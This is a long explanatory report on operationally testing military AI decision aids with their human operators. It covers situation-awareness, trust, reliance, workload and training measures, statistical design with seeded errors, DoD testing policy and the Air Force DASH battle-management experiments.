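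To choose the questions, testers first interview experienced people about the operator's goals, the decisions those goals require and the information each decision depends on, a method called goal-directed task analysis. For someone supervising five drones, a question about perception might be which drone is lowest on fuel. A question about understanding might be which drone can't finish its task with the fuel it has, and a question about projection might be which drone will need the operator's attention next. With an AI system, some questions should concern the AI itself, such as what it is trying to do or whether it has stopped receiving data from a sensor.

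The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Mica Endsley introduced in 1988, stops a simulated mission at random moments and hides the displays. The operator answers questions from memory, and her score is the share of answers that match the state of the simulation. The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) leaves the simulation running. The operator receives an alert that a question is waiting, accepts the question when she has a quiet moment, and scores higher the faster she answers correctly.

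SAGAT and SPAM measure different kinds of knowledge. An operator who doesn't remember a drone's fuel level but can find it in two seconds does badly on SAGAT and well on SPAM. That favours SPAM when there is too much information for anyone to remember. But a SPAM question about fuel may also prompt her to look at a gauge she had been neglecting, which would improve the awareness the question is supposed to measure.

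Green and colleagues cite two meta-analyses that found both methods reliable and about equally good at predicting performance. Endsley wrote one of the meta-analyses, so she was partly assessing her own technique, but other researchers carried out the second. In an experiment she published in 1995, operators monitoring a fully automated system understood the situation less well than those working with partial automation or none. Mission results can easily conceal this loss of understanding if the automation performs well during the test.

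Both methods interrupt the operator, which is a serious drawback in an operational test meant to resemble real use. Green and colleagues suggest running them in a simulator, or in a separate exercise that takes less than a day, involves some of the participants and follows a more tightly controlled mission.

### Why self-rated awareness is not awareness

Most operational tests rely on surveys, which are easier to run, but operators asked afterwards how aware they were cannot report what they failed to notice. An operator who saw only three of the four aircraft in her sector may sincerely give herself the top rating, while a colleague who saw all four and spent the mission worrying about where the fourth was going may rate herself lower.

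The best-known survey is the Situational Awareness Rating Technique (SART). The operator rates how well she understood the situation, how much attention it demanded and how much attention she could supply. Her score is

*SA* = *U* − (*D* − *S*)

where *U* is understanding, *D* is demand and *S* is supply. Suppose she rates her understanding and her supply of attention at 5 on a scale of 1 to 7. If demand was 3, her score is 7, and if demand was 6 it falls to 4, although by her own account she understood both situations equally well. This is why critics object that SART largely measures workload. Green and colleagues report that it predicts mission performance only weakly, and that a meta-analysis found it did not predict scores on objective questions. The Mission Awareness Rating Scale, a survey for infantry that covers perception, understanding and projection separately, did not predict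 mission performance at all in another meta-analysis.

Ratings by an expert observer may do better. One scale for rating platoon leaders in urban combat has some evidence from both objective questions and performance. But the observer sees only what a leader does, and testers have to rebuild the scale for any other job.

Self-ratings can still be useful alongside objective scores. If two operators both answer 40% of the questions correctly, the one who rates her awareness at 7 out of 7 is in more danger than the one who rates it at 3, because the second has a reason to ask for help.

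Green and colleagues also propose a measure that would not interrupt anyone. Commanders routinely tell units which facts about the enemy and the surroundings they most need, and units report back. If a sensor operator should have reported 50 facts, testers could count how many she reported and how many of those were right, and time each report. Green and colleagues stress that the proposal is untested. AI would complicate it, because if software drafts the reports and the operator forwards them, their accuracy may reflect the software's performance much more than her knowledge.

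### Rating trust

The Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST) is a questionnaire from the Institute for Defense Analyses. Users rate, from 1 to 7, how much they agree with nine statements. Four statements concern users' understanding of what the system should do, what it can do, what it can't do and how it carries out its tasks. The other five concern performance: whether the system helps users reach their goals, performs consistently, works as it should, provides information they are comfortable relying on and rarely surprises them.

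An overall average can hide the difference between these two groups. Suppose an operator's ratings average 6 for understanding and 3 for performance. Her overall score is (4 × 6 + 5 × 3)/9 ≈ 4.3, which suggests moderate trust. The separate averages suggest that she thinks she understands the system well and that it performs poorly, and she may be right.

When Wojton, Porter and colleagues introduced TOAST in 2020, they tested it on a sample of people with military ties and a sample of civilians. In both samples, the statements fell into the two expected groups, and people's scores predicted their scores on measures of related concepts. These results are good evidence that the questionnaire captures a consistent attitude, but they don't show whether people act on that attitude.

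In *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems*, Porter and Fealing (2022) had 294 people sort pictures of full cartridges and empty casings, either by hand or by leaving the job to a simulated AI named Helper. Helper was right 90% of the time for half of the participants and 60% of the time for the other half. Participants first chose whether to use Helper for each picture separately. Later they chose for four pictures at once, and the penalty for each mistake varied between blocks from 1 point to 100. They filled in TOAST before training, after the single-picture stage and at the end.

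After the single pictures, trust fell among people with the less accurate Helper and did not change significantly among the others, as one would hope. After the blocks, trust fell in both groups, although Helper was as accurate as before. Porter and Fealing suggest that people may have disliked being unable to change their minds after each picture. A falling TOAST score can therefore reflect both how well a system works and how people have to use it.

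The final scores did not correlate with how strongly a participant's choice to sort by hand depended on the penalty (*r* = −0.03). In a sample of this size, that makes anything more than a weak relationship unlikely. The result is narrow, though, because it concerns people's response to rising penalties, not how often they used Helper. The penalty also had little effect overall, since people sorted by hand in 56% to 69% of blocks on average at every penalty level. And a participant who can easily tell a cartridge from a casing has good reason to sort by hand even if she trusts Helper to be right nine times in ten. The experiment is a strong reason not to infer reliance from a trust score, although it doesn't show that TOAST is useless.

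The statements about understanding have another weakness when the system is opaque, because they measure how well users believe they understand it. The operator who wrongly thinks her classifier can answer "I don't know" might well give herself 7 for understanding its limitations. If she also predicts its outputs poorly, the tester can see that she is overconfident.

To see whether trust is calibrated, testers need ratings from more than one condition. They can give operators the same unaltered questionnaire twice, once after a mission over desert and once after a mission over a town. If the aid is much worse in towns and the scores are the same, trust has not followed performance. Rewriting the statements for each condition, for example by replacing "the system" with "the aid's labels in towns", could undermine the questionnaire's validation. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification*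 (2025) warns how easily this happens, though it concerns a different and widely used trust scale.

### Counting good and bad reliance

The most important behavioural measures are the share of the AI's errors that an operator catches and the share of its correct outputs that she overrides. A tester needs both to tell whether her checks improve accuracy, because an operator who rejects every output catches every error but also overrides every correct output.

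Schemmer and colleagues define two measures of appropriate reliance that also account for what the person would have answered alone. As in most experiments on reliance, she answers both before and after seeing the AI's advice. Relative AI reliance is the rate at which she switches to the AI's answer when her first answer was wrong and the AI's was right. Relative self-reliance is the rate at which she keeps her first answer when it was right and the AI's was wrong.

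Suppose an operator labels 100 vehicles this way and never changes her answer when she and the AI are both right or both wrong.

| First answer | AI's advice | Vehicles | What she does | Correct in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | Keeps her answer | 60 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | Switches in 15 | 15 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | Keeps her answer in 4 | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Keeps her answer | 0 |

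Her relative AI reliance is 15/20, or 75%, and her relative self-reliance is 4/10, or 40%. With the AI's help she gets 79 vehicles right instead of 70, but the AI alone would have got 80. She takes good advice fairly well but gives up her own correct answers too easily. If she had kept 6 of those 10 correct answers instead of 4, she would have beaten the AI by one vehicle. A tester who recorded only that she switched in 21 of 30 disagreements would not know which of the two skills she needed to improve.

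The physicians who answered clinical questions with a language model had nearly equal scores on the equivalents of these measures, so they were about equally prone to both mistakes.

Both measures leave out cases in which the operator and the AI make the same mistake, which may be the most dangerous because nothing prompts anyone to look again. They also depend on small numbers of cases. If a relative self-reliance of 40% is based on only 10 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 69%. Finally, both measures require the operator to answer before seeing the AI's answer, so if the AI's label appears first in real use, the test measures a somewhat different task.

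### How long taking over takes

For a system that acts on its own, catching an error means stopping it in time. A tester can time each stage of the operator's response. Suppose a drone begins to stray from its route. The operator looks at it 9 seconds later, orders it to stop at 14 seconds and has it back on its route at 31.

A long delay before she looks suggests that the display or her workload kept her from noticing. A long delay between looking and ordering is more likely a sign of opacity, since she may be wondering whether the drone has gone wrong or is avoiding something she cannot see. If the delay comes after the order, she may need practice with the controls. The total of 31 seconds would not show which of these problems to fix.

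A test of how quickly operators intervene should start timing when the system goes wrong, not when an alarm sounds, because many of an AI's errors set off no alarm. The results also need to account for operators who never react. If eight of ten operators stop the drone after an average of 12 seconds and the other two don't notice the problem, the average leaves out the two who failed. It is better to report how many of the ten stopped the drone before it could do harm.

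### Rating workload

NASA-TLX, the Task Load Index that Sandra Hart and colleagues developed at NASA in the 1980s, is a widely used workload questionnaire. Operators rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration, each from 0 to 100. They then go through all 15 possible pairs of these factors and choose the one in each pair that contributed more to their workload. The number of times they choose a factor, from 0 to 5, is its weight *w*, and the overall score is the weighted average of the ratings *r*:

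*W* = (*w*₁*r*₁ + … + *w*₆*r*₆)/15

| Factor | Rating | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Time pressure | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Performance | 30 | 3 | 90 |
| Effort | 60 | 2 | 120 |
| Frustration | 50 | 1 | 50 |

The products add up to 940, so this operator's workload is 940/15, or about 63. Some testers save time by skipping the weighting and taking a plain average of the ratings. Her score would then be 50, so scores from the two methods are not interchangeable.

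The performance scale runs the opposite way from what people expect. A low rating means the operator thinks she did well, just as low ratings are good on the other five scales. Taylor (2026), in *Tipping the Scales*, a doctoral dissertation on the questionnaire's design, found that this reversal confuses people and leads to wrong responses. If the operator in the example is pleased with her work and marks 70 instead of 30, her workload score rises by 40 × 3/15 = 8 points. A buyer comparing two systems could easily mistake that for a real difference in workload.

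Hart's original paper on NASA-TLX reported a test of the questionnaire's validity but not of its reliability, according to *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025), an entry in the HRI Scale Database of questionnaires for human-robot interaction research. The paper also did not test how the six items group together. The database rates NASA-TLX 38 for quality, compared with 46 for an older alternative, the Subjective Workload Assessment Technique. These ratings seem to reflect what the developers first documented, so they do not cover the decades of research that followed.

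Operators usually fill in the workload questionnaire only once, at the end, and better wording would not fix that limitation. Someone who had seven quiet hours and ten desperate minutes has to give one rating for both. Testers can ask for separate ratings of the routine period and the failure. They should also count skipped checks, since operators can keep their workload comfortable by not checking.

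### Rating the training

Testers use the Operational Assessment of Training Scale (OATS) to find out what operators think of their training. Lillard, Vickers and colleagues designed it with the US Army's test organisation (*Measuring Training Efficacy*, 2022). It has two parts, one on whether the training was relevant and one on whether it was effective, and their analysis confirmed that the answers group in this way. A short form with three items for each part also fitted the data well.

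That analysis supports the structure of the questionnaire, but it doesn't show that people who rate their training highly have learned more. Trainees may rate a clear, well-organised course as relevant and effective even if it covers last year's version of a model and teaches them to expect errors the model no longer makes. New operators also can't easily judge whether a course has left out a failure they will encounter months later. Testers can compare each operator's OATS ratings with her prediction scores from before and after the course. High ratings without improved scores would suggest that trainees enjoyed the course but that it needs different examples.

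### What a pulse or a glance can show

Testers have long hoped to assess an operator's state from physical measurements, because questionnaires come after the event and questions during it interrupt her. Cameras can follow her eyes and a chest strap can record her heartbeat throughout a mission without interrupting her. Green and colleagues report that, according to a 2020 meta-analysis, eye tracking and cardiovascular measures can be used to assess situation awareness, but that more research is needed before anyone can recommend a particular method. The equipment is often expensive, the analysis needs specialists, and the recordings are health data that testers must protect.

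A physiological reading is hard to interpret because many different things can produce it. Suppose a pilot's heart beats faster while software flies her aircraft through a tight turn. She may distrust the software, but her body is also working against the force of the turn, the cockpit is hot, and she may be enjoying herself. Comparing the reading with one from the same turn flown by a human pilot would allow for the force and the heat, but it wouldn't separate distrust from excitement at something new.

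A signal related to distrust can still be a poor detector of it. Suppose a pilot feels distrust during 50 of 1,000 minutes, and her pulse is raised in 80% of those 50 minutes but only 20% of the other 950. Her pulse is then raised in 40 minutes of distrust and 190 other minutes, so she feels distrust in only 40 of the 230 minutes when her pulse is raised, or about 17%.

Gaze data show where a person looked, but she can look straight at a thing without recognising it, or look away from a display because she already knows what is on it. In the British mammography experiment, readers found far fewer cancers when the AI had missed them, although their eyes settled on those images almost as often as without the AI.

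Pulse and eye-tracking readings are more useful for choosing what to ask operators about. If an operator's pulse jumps two minutes before she disengages the software, an interviewer can replay that moment and ask what she saw. The interviewer can do the same if eye tracking shows that she never looked at a warning she later says she ignored.

### What the Pentagon's manual lists

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of AI-enabled systems but not yet generative ones, lists what to evaluate in human-machine integration (paragraph 3.3). It mostly leaves the method open, so the right-hand column below suggests measures that would fit.

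| Item in the manual | A measure that would fit |
|---|---|
| (a) The tasks of the system, including its human, and what might prevent success | Goal-directed task analysis |
| (b) Usability | Observed slips with the interface, and interviews about them |
| (c) Accuracy, unintended tasks, response time and "workload" | System logs |
| (d) How well the user can predict and interpret the system's actions, including outside its expected envelope | Predictions of the next output, scored separately for right and wrong outputs |
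| (e) Confidence between user and system | TOAST in several conditions, compared with reliance |
| (f) The user's ability to recognise and react to unexpected behaviour | Errors caught, and time to take over |
| (g) Instructions and resources for users | OATS, with prediction scores before and after training |
| (h) Effectiveness and suitability of human-machine teaming | Results of the team, compared with the human alone and the AI alone |

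Items (d) and (f) are well chosen and matter most for an opaque system. To test them properly, a tester has to find out whether users know when the system has left the conditions it can handle, and whether they can do anything about it.

Item (e) is weaker because it refers only to the existence of confidence, so an operator who completely trusts a bad system would satisfy it. The Department of Defense's guidebook for developmental testing is better on this point because it names calibrated trust as something to test. The manual's list also does not explicitly include correct outputs that the user overrides. Testers could count these under (h), but a tester who worked only from (f) would look for operators who miss errors and overlook operators who introduce errors by overriding correct outputs.

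In item (c), the manual defines "workload" as how much work the system can handle, which is closer to what an engineer would call capacity. The operator's burden is a separate measure and may get worse as capacity improves. An aid that labels 600 vehicles an hour does well on item (c), even if its operator can check only 180 of them.

The Department of Defense does call for quantitative cognitive and physiological assessments of operators in paragraph 3.1, to inform the system's development. The list in paragraph 3.3 is also open-ended, so testers can add NASA-TLX or a count of skipped checks. But a program office could follow the wording of item (c), "workload", by reporting only the 600 labels an hour, without learning whether operators can keep up.

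## How should the test be designed?

Testers will learn whether operators can keep up with an AI aid only if the operators have as much to do in the test as they will in service. *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* (Singh and Szajnfarber, 2025) argues that testing has concentrated on the technology's own performance and reliability and neglected how the technology fits in with its operators, though that fit may affect its performance.

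An invented example, with made-up numbers, shows what testers have to decide. An army unit is considering an AI aid that labels vehicles in drone video as military or civilian. In each two-person crew, one person watches the video and accepts or reverses each label, while the other handles the radio and reports to the commander.

Before the test, the commander writes down what would justify buying the aid. Crews using it must get more labels right than crews working without it or the aid working alone, and they must correct at least half of the aid's errors. If he waited for the results before setting a standard, he could easily choose one that the aid had already met.

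### Which crews to test

The testers choose 12 crews at random from the unit's roster: six that have just finished their training and six that have identified vehicles for at least a year. They don't use volunteers, who might be keener on AI than their colleagues, or the vendor's staff, who would know the aid's weak points. All the crews take the ordinary course on the aid, and nobody from the vendor sits beside them during the test.

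The test includes both new and experienced people because they may make different mistakes. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma et al., 2026) describes 20 professionals who took a company's data-science hiring assessment with the help of the same AI agent. Those who delegated more to the agent finished more of the assessment but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and scrutinised the agent's work, but they finished less. If this pattern holds for other jobs, a test with only experts would miss much of the invalid work, and a test that only counted finished work would rank the experts too low.

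### The crew, the aid and both together

The testers measure the crews without the aid, the aid without the crews, and the two together. Measuring the aid alone takes little work, because they only have to run the software on the recordings. Without that measurement, they could not tell whether the crews improve on the aid. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the people alone or the AI alone.

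Even a very capable aid can make its user less accurate. According to WebWire's *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, a press release about research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, this can happen when the user doesn't realise that the AI's output repeats something she already knows. Suppose an operator is 80% sure that a vehicle is military because it seems to have a turret. The aid also labels it "military", because of the same turret. If she treats the label as separate evidence of equal strength, she multiplies odds of 4:1 by 4:1 and gets 16:1, or about 94%. But the turret is still the only evidence, so she should remain 80% sure. At 94% she may skip a second look that would have shown her that the "turret" was a storage tank on the back of a farm vehicle.

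Each crew works with and without the aid, so the testers can compare the crew's performance in the two conditions. A crew would remember vehicles it had already seen, so the testers prepare two sets of recordings of similar difficulty. Half of the crews start with the aid and half without it, and each set is used equally often with and without the aid. If every crew started without the aid, the testers could not separate the aid's benefit from that of a day's practice.

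### Conditions and seeded errors

With the aid, each crew carries out four missions of 250 vehicles each. Two are over desert in clear daylight, where the aid mislabels 0.8% of vehicles. The other two are over a town at dusk, where it mislabels 3.2%. The unit accepts an error rate of up to 2%, so the dusk missions lie outside the aid's performance envelope. The testers tell the crews nothing about this beyond what the course has taught them, partly to see whether they notice.

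One mission in each pair shows 50 vehicles an hour, and the other shows 125 and adds steady radio traffic. If the dusk missions were always the busy ones, the testers could not tell whether crews missed errors because they were rushed or because of the dusk conditions.

At those error rates, each daylight mission should contain 2 wrong labels and each dusk mission 8, for a total of 20 per crew. To get exactly these numbers, the testers play back recorded labels instead of running the aid live, and choose which errors to include. They use errors the aid has made, because invented errors might be too obvious, such as a city bus in plain view labeled "military", or might follow a pattern that the aid's own errors do not.

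A panel of experienced analysts first studies each of these clips without a time limit. If the panel cannot see that the label is wrong, the testers leave the clip out of the catch rate, because missing the error would reflect the camera's limits, not the crew's.

The testers also count how many of the 980 correct labels each crew spoils.

### Letting crews ignore the aid

Crews must be free to switch the aid off or ignore its labels. If the testers require crews to use it, they won't learn who would have abandoned it in service. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* mentions earlier Pentagon tests of AI assistants in fighter cockpits, in which at least one pilot turned the assistant off because he was convinced it would endanger him. If he had been required to leave it on, the testers might have recorded a successful flight by a pilot who would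 never have flown with the assistant in combat.

Letting crews choose when to use the aid makes the results harder to interpret. Suppose a crew consults the aid mainly about blurred vehicles and gets 85% of those right, but gets 95% right on the clear ones it labels unaided. The aided score may be lower simply because blurred vehicles are harder to label. The testers should therefore compare all the missions in which the aid was available with all those in which it was not, whether or not the crews used it. They can then use the logs and interviews to find out why a crew ignored the aid.

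After the scripted missions, each crew spends two hours in free play. Other soldiers drive simulated vehicles and try to fool both the crew and the aid, and the commander changes his orders. Hawley found that problems with Patriot still appeared when events in tests departed from the script. A driver might throw a tarpaulin over a truck's cargo, or a busy crew might start accepting every "civilian" label so that it can concentrate on the others. The testers use these sessions to find problems they had not thought to test. They cannot combine the results into a catch rate, because every session is different.

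### Finding the failures first

The crews' missions cover only a few conditions, and testers often estimate performance in the others by fitting a smooth curve through the results. This can make a learned model look more predictable than it is.

Suppose the aid labels 97% of trucks correctly when the sun is 10 degrees above the horizon, and 98% at 30 and 50 degrees. A smooth curve fitted to these results predicts between 97% and 98% at 20 degrees. But at that angle, roof racks cast shadows that look like gun barrels, and accuracy falls to 60%. Testing more trucks at the original three angles would narrow the margin of error around the wrong prediction without revealing the drop, because the calculation assumes that accuracy changes smoothly between those angles.

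According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), one difficulty with black-box components is that their performance in untested scenarios is unknown. The guidebook excludes decision aids that take no physical action, such as this one, but they present the same difficulty.

Running more missions would be a slow way to find such failures. If the aid fails in 2% of conditions and the crews' missions sample 50 conditions at random, the missions have a 36% chance of including none of the conditions in which it fails (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). Testers can run the model on thousands of recordings overnight because they don't need a crew. They can then slightly vary the sun, distance and camera angle in the recordings with the worst results, and keep changing them in whichever direction lowers accuracy.

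The crews' testers use the failures from this search as seeded errors and mission settings. After free play, they give any new failures the crews came across to the model's testers, who can continue the search from there.

Searching for failures doesn't show how often they will occur in service. Suppose trucks with roof racks, seen with the sun at 20 degrees, make up one vehicle in 200, and the aid mislabels 40% of them. Those mistakes add only 0.2 percentage points to its overall error rate. Testers need ordinary field recordings to estimate how common each kind of failure is, and they have to mix the seeded errors in those proportions to get a realistic catch rate.

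### How much 240 errors can show

Twelve crews with 20 seeded errors each give 240 chances to catch an error. If the results were independent and the crews caught 60%, the 95% margin of error would be about ±6 percentage points. But results from the same crew are correlated, because a crew that opens every image will catch most of its errors and a crew that trusts the aid will miss most of them.

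For *k* crews with *m* errors each, the equivalent number of independent trials is

*n* = *km*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

where *ρ* is the correlation between results within a crew. If *ρ* is 0, every error counts in full. If it is 1, a crew catches either all its errors or none, and 20 errors reveal no more than one would. At 0.2, the test is worth 240/(1 + 19 × 0.2) = 50 independent trials. The margin for a catch rate *p* is approximately

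1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

which for 60% and 50 trials is about ±14 points. The true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 46% to 74%, so the testers cannot be sure that crews meet the commander's standard of one half.

| Crews | Errors per crew | Total errors | Equivalent independent trials | Margin at a 60% catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 20 | 240 | 50 | ±14 points |
| 12 | 40 | 480 | 55 | ±13 points |
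| 24 | 10 | 240 | 86 | ±10 points |
| 48 | 5 | 240 | 133 | ±8 points |

Spreading the same 240 errors over more crews helps much more than doubling the errors per crew, which adds little. With 12 crews and this correlation, no number of errors could provide more information than 60 independent trials.

Testers usually don't know the correlation beforehand. If it were 0.4, the 240 errors would give only as much information as 28 independent trials, and the margin would be ±18 points. A short pilot can give a rough estimate of the correlation, but planning for a high one is safer.

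Comparing new crews with experienced ones is even harder, because each group of six contributes about 25 independent trials and the margin of error on the difference between them is about ±27 percentage points. The test can detect that new crews miss nearly everything, but it can't detect that they are 10 points worse.

### When errors are too rare to count

Each crew can meet 20 errors in 14 hours only because this aid mislabels 2% of vehicles. If it mislabeled one in 2,000, a crew would have to label 40,000 vehicles to meet 20 errors, which would take 320 hours even at the busy pace. The testers could put 20 errors among 1,000 vehicles, but that would be 40 times the real rate. A crew that has just caught three errors will probably look harder for the fourth, so the test would overstate the share of errors that crews catch in service.

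One remedy is to report each crew's first error separately. Each crew works through a long run of correct labels before it meets a wrong one, as it would in service. This gives only 12 results, but each comes from a different crew that has had no warning. If five of the 12 crews catch the error, the rate is 42%, give or take about 28 points. If the crews later catch 80% of frequent errors, the testers have good reason to doubt that crews would do as well in service.

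The testers can also vary the error rate. Some crews might see one wrong label in 50 and others one in 200. If the first group catches 60% of the wrong labels and the second catches 45%, the catch rate at one in 2,000 is probably below 45%, although the testers can't say by how much.

A third approach is to spread the errors over ordinary training. If a unit hides one wrong label a month in each crew's simulator sessions, crews see errors at close to the real rate, and the unit has 144 results from 12 crews after a year. By then the developer may have replaced the model, so this method works better for monitoring crews than for deciding whether to buy the aid.

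### The invented results

Suppose the crews label 93% of vehicles correctly on their own and the aid alone labels 98% correctly. With the aid, the average crew corrects 12 of the aid's 20 errors and changes 5 correct labels to wrong ones, which brings accuracy to 98.7%. The aid meets the commander's first condition, and the crews' 60% catch rate appears to meet the second, but the results from the separate missions are less encouraging.

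| Mission | Seeded errors, all crews | Corrected | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight, 50 vehicles an hour | 24 | 14 | 58% |
| Daylight, 125 vehicles an hour | 24 | 7 | 29% |
| Dusk, 50 vehicles an hour | 96 | 76 | 79% |
| Dusk, 125 vehicles an hour | 96 | 47 | 49% |

Crews catch fewer errors when they are busy, and also fewer in daylight, when errors are rare. The 29% figure comes from only 24 errors, so its margin is about ±20 points, but the true rate is still unlikely to be above one half.

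The overall figure of 60% also gives too much weight to dusk. Half of the test vehicles appear at dusk, but suppose only a tenth do in service. Of every 1,000 vehicles in service, the aid would then mislabel about 7.2 in daylight and 3.2 at dusk. In the test, crews caught 21 of 48 errors in daylight and 123 of 192 at dusk. At those rates, they would catch about half of all errors in service, not 60%.

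The commander could reasonably accept the aid for quiet periods and add a third crew member for busy ones. That would change how the crew works, so the testers would have to repeat the busy missions with crews of three before anyone relied on the new arrangement.

### Choosing the model with its users

The developer has already chosen the model by the time a finished aid reaches a test like this, and that choice affects which errors crews can catch. Suppose one candidate mislabels 20 vehicles in 1,000, with no visible pattern, and another mislabels 25, of which 20 are under camouflage nets. Tests without users would favour the first model because it makes fewer errors. A crew has time to check 100 vehicles and corrects 90% of the errors it checks. With the first model, it can do no better than check at random, so it corrects about 2 errors and leaves 18. With the second, it checks the 100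 vehicles under nets, corrects 18 errors and leaves 7.

Testers can discover this before the developer builds an interface, by playing the recorded labels of both candidates to a few crews. *Safe and Effective* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends placing operators with developers early in a program, because design changes cost more later. It also recommends that program offices, testers and operators keep revising the measures together, since good technical scores may not mean good performance in operations. In this example, the crews would probably have asked for a count of the errors left after checking.

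The testers need 12 fresh crews for the main test to find out how ordinary users will manage. The few crews who help to choose the model cannot replace these 12, because they have learned its weaknesses during development.

### Checks after fielding

Once the aid is in service, nobody knows the right label for most of the vehicles it labels. Each month, the unit can have another crew label a random 200 of them without seeing the aid's labels, and then investigate the disagreements. At a 2% error rate, the sample contains only about four errors, so a small change would take many months to detect. A rise to 10%, or about 20 errors, would be clear within a month or two.

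The logs can reveal changes in the crews' behaviour sooner. If crews open the image for 60% of labels in the first month and 15% in the sixth, they are checking less, even if the aid is as accurate as before. The unit can then seed errors in a training session to see how many the crews miss. It should never seed errors in a live mission, where someone might act on a false label.

Repeating the whole test after every update would be too expensive, but skipping human tests altogether would be unsafe. The unit could use rules like these:

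| What has changed | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The model, with no new errors on vehicles that crews usually accept unchecked | Tests of the model only |
| The model, with new errors on such vehicles | A short test of a few crews on those vehicles, after a briefing |
| The meaning or display of labels, for example a new "unknown" category | Questions about what the aid will show, then a short test |
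| The pace, the crew's size or role, or the region in which it works | The full test |

Testers should also measure the catch rate again after a large gain in accuracy, because crews may check less once errors become rare. Small losses can also accumulate. If each of ten updates loses 1% of the labels that the previous version got right, the last version could have lost nearly 10% of the labels that the original got right, without any single change looking serious. Testers should therefore compare each new version with both its immediate predecessor and the version that crews used in the last human test.

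### The Air Force's DASH experiments

Since 2025 the US Air Force has run two-week experiments called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Software developers work with battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons in combat, to build AI tools and then try them out in simulated missions. The fullest official description of the design is Henley (2025), *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, written for the Air Force's public affairs office.

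In the first sprint, the tools worked out which actions against a target or other object were possible, permissible and desirable. The Air Force had real crews work through a scenario with their existing equipment, then through similar scenarios with the new tools, changing the details so that crews could not rely on memory. With the tools, average decision time fell sevenfold, and the software's errors were "on par with human error". Because the scenario without the tools came first, some of the improvement may have come from practice, although practice alone is unlikely to make people seven times faster.

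The second sprint, on matching weapons to targets, shows why speed is a poor measure by itself. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in one hour. A battle manager who took 10 seconds to check each solution would need nearly 17 hours to check 6,000. Air Force researchers also collected data on workload, but Henley gives no results.

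Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the software in this sprint generated plans about 400 times faster than people. Major General Robert Claude, who took part, gave The War Zone figures that seem to explain the ratio. The software produced ten plans in about 8 seconds (0.8 seconds per plan), while the crews produced three in 16 minutes (320 seconds per plan). But Claude added that not all of the software's plans would have worked. For example, the software might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud.

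Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that crews in the third sprint took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and 48% of these were viable and tactically valid. The best AI tool, working without a crew, produced them in under a minute, and 97% were valid. Henley gives no score for crews using the tools, although the Air Force intends crews and tools to work together. Seven teams supplied tools, so the best tool's score is also weak evidence of how a typical one would perform.

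The comparison also put the crews at a disadvantage. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the program, listed several reservations in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave crews problems outside their normal training and put them under time pressure. Crews worked with unclassified substitutes for their usual networks and data, and had to absorb about 20 pages of new material. The company behind the best tool had cleaned up all the data and rewritten the text for its software. Unfamiliar conditions help show where crews struggle, but the 48% may understate how well they plan in their normal work. Ohlund also said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

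Henley reports trust through participants' comments. One initially sceptical lieutenant said her trust grew because some outputs were "about 80% solutions" that she could build on. That suggests she felt free to change them, but it doesn't show whether crews trusted the tools less on problems where the tools did worse. Henley's accounts of the three sprints don't mention seeded errors, so they provide no catch rate.

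Later experiments have been broader. One combined tools from the first three sprints and added Space Force crew members, according to EIN Presswire's *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint*. Ohlund said afterwards that the analysis was continuing but that early trends showed much faster decisions (Host, 2026, *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment*). Executive Gov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* reports that researchers collected workload data in another sprint, but gives no measurements.

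The sprints have strengths as developmental testing. Operators and developers worked together, and the developers changed the tools within days in response to the operators' comments. But this means the crews who tried the tools had helped to shape them. To decide whether to field the finished tools, the Air Force would need to directly compare other crews working with and without them.

The organisers could add seeded errors with little extra work. In the third sprint, they announced weather effects manually because the simulation could not fully include them. In the same way, they could let a tool recommend an infrared-guided weapon, then announce low cloud over the target and count how many crews reject the plan.

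## Who requires such tests, and are they done?

The organisers of the Air Force sprints could add seeded errors, but the Pentagon's main rule on such testing, DoD Manual 5000.101 on operational testing, does not require anyone to do so. The manual requires a program to evaluate how well people work with its AI, but it does not set how many crews to test or what share of the errors they must catch.

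### What binds a program office

The manual took effect on 9 December 2024 and applies to the whole department. A program office's test strategy must include a plan for evaluating human-machine teaming. Testers must also evaluate how the model interacts with its users once it is part of a complete system, and their verdict must draw on the manual's list of measures, such as whether users can predict what the system will do. After fielding, the program office must set criteria for retesting, and testers must support safeguards such as a way to return to an earlier version if a new one performs badly, which a handler who refused an update would also need.

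A weak plan could still meet the requirement on teaming. A program office that proposed a questionnaire for ten operators after a single mission would have a plan for evaluating human-machine teaming, and so would one that proposed 12 crews and 240 seeded errors. For the programs it oversees, the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) decides whether such a plan is good enough. According to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the office approved 28 overall test strategies and 87 individual test plans that year, many of them with conditions. It rejected one of each, in both cases because the program lacked the resources to check its simulations.

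The CDAO's testing framework and the Pentagon's guidebooks for developmental testing are advisory, so program offices don't have to follow them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, has recommended that the Pentagon revise its test policies to require continuing input from the people who will use a system. The Pentagon agreed with seven of the GAO report's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

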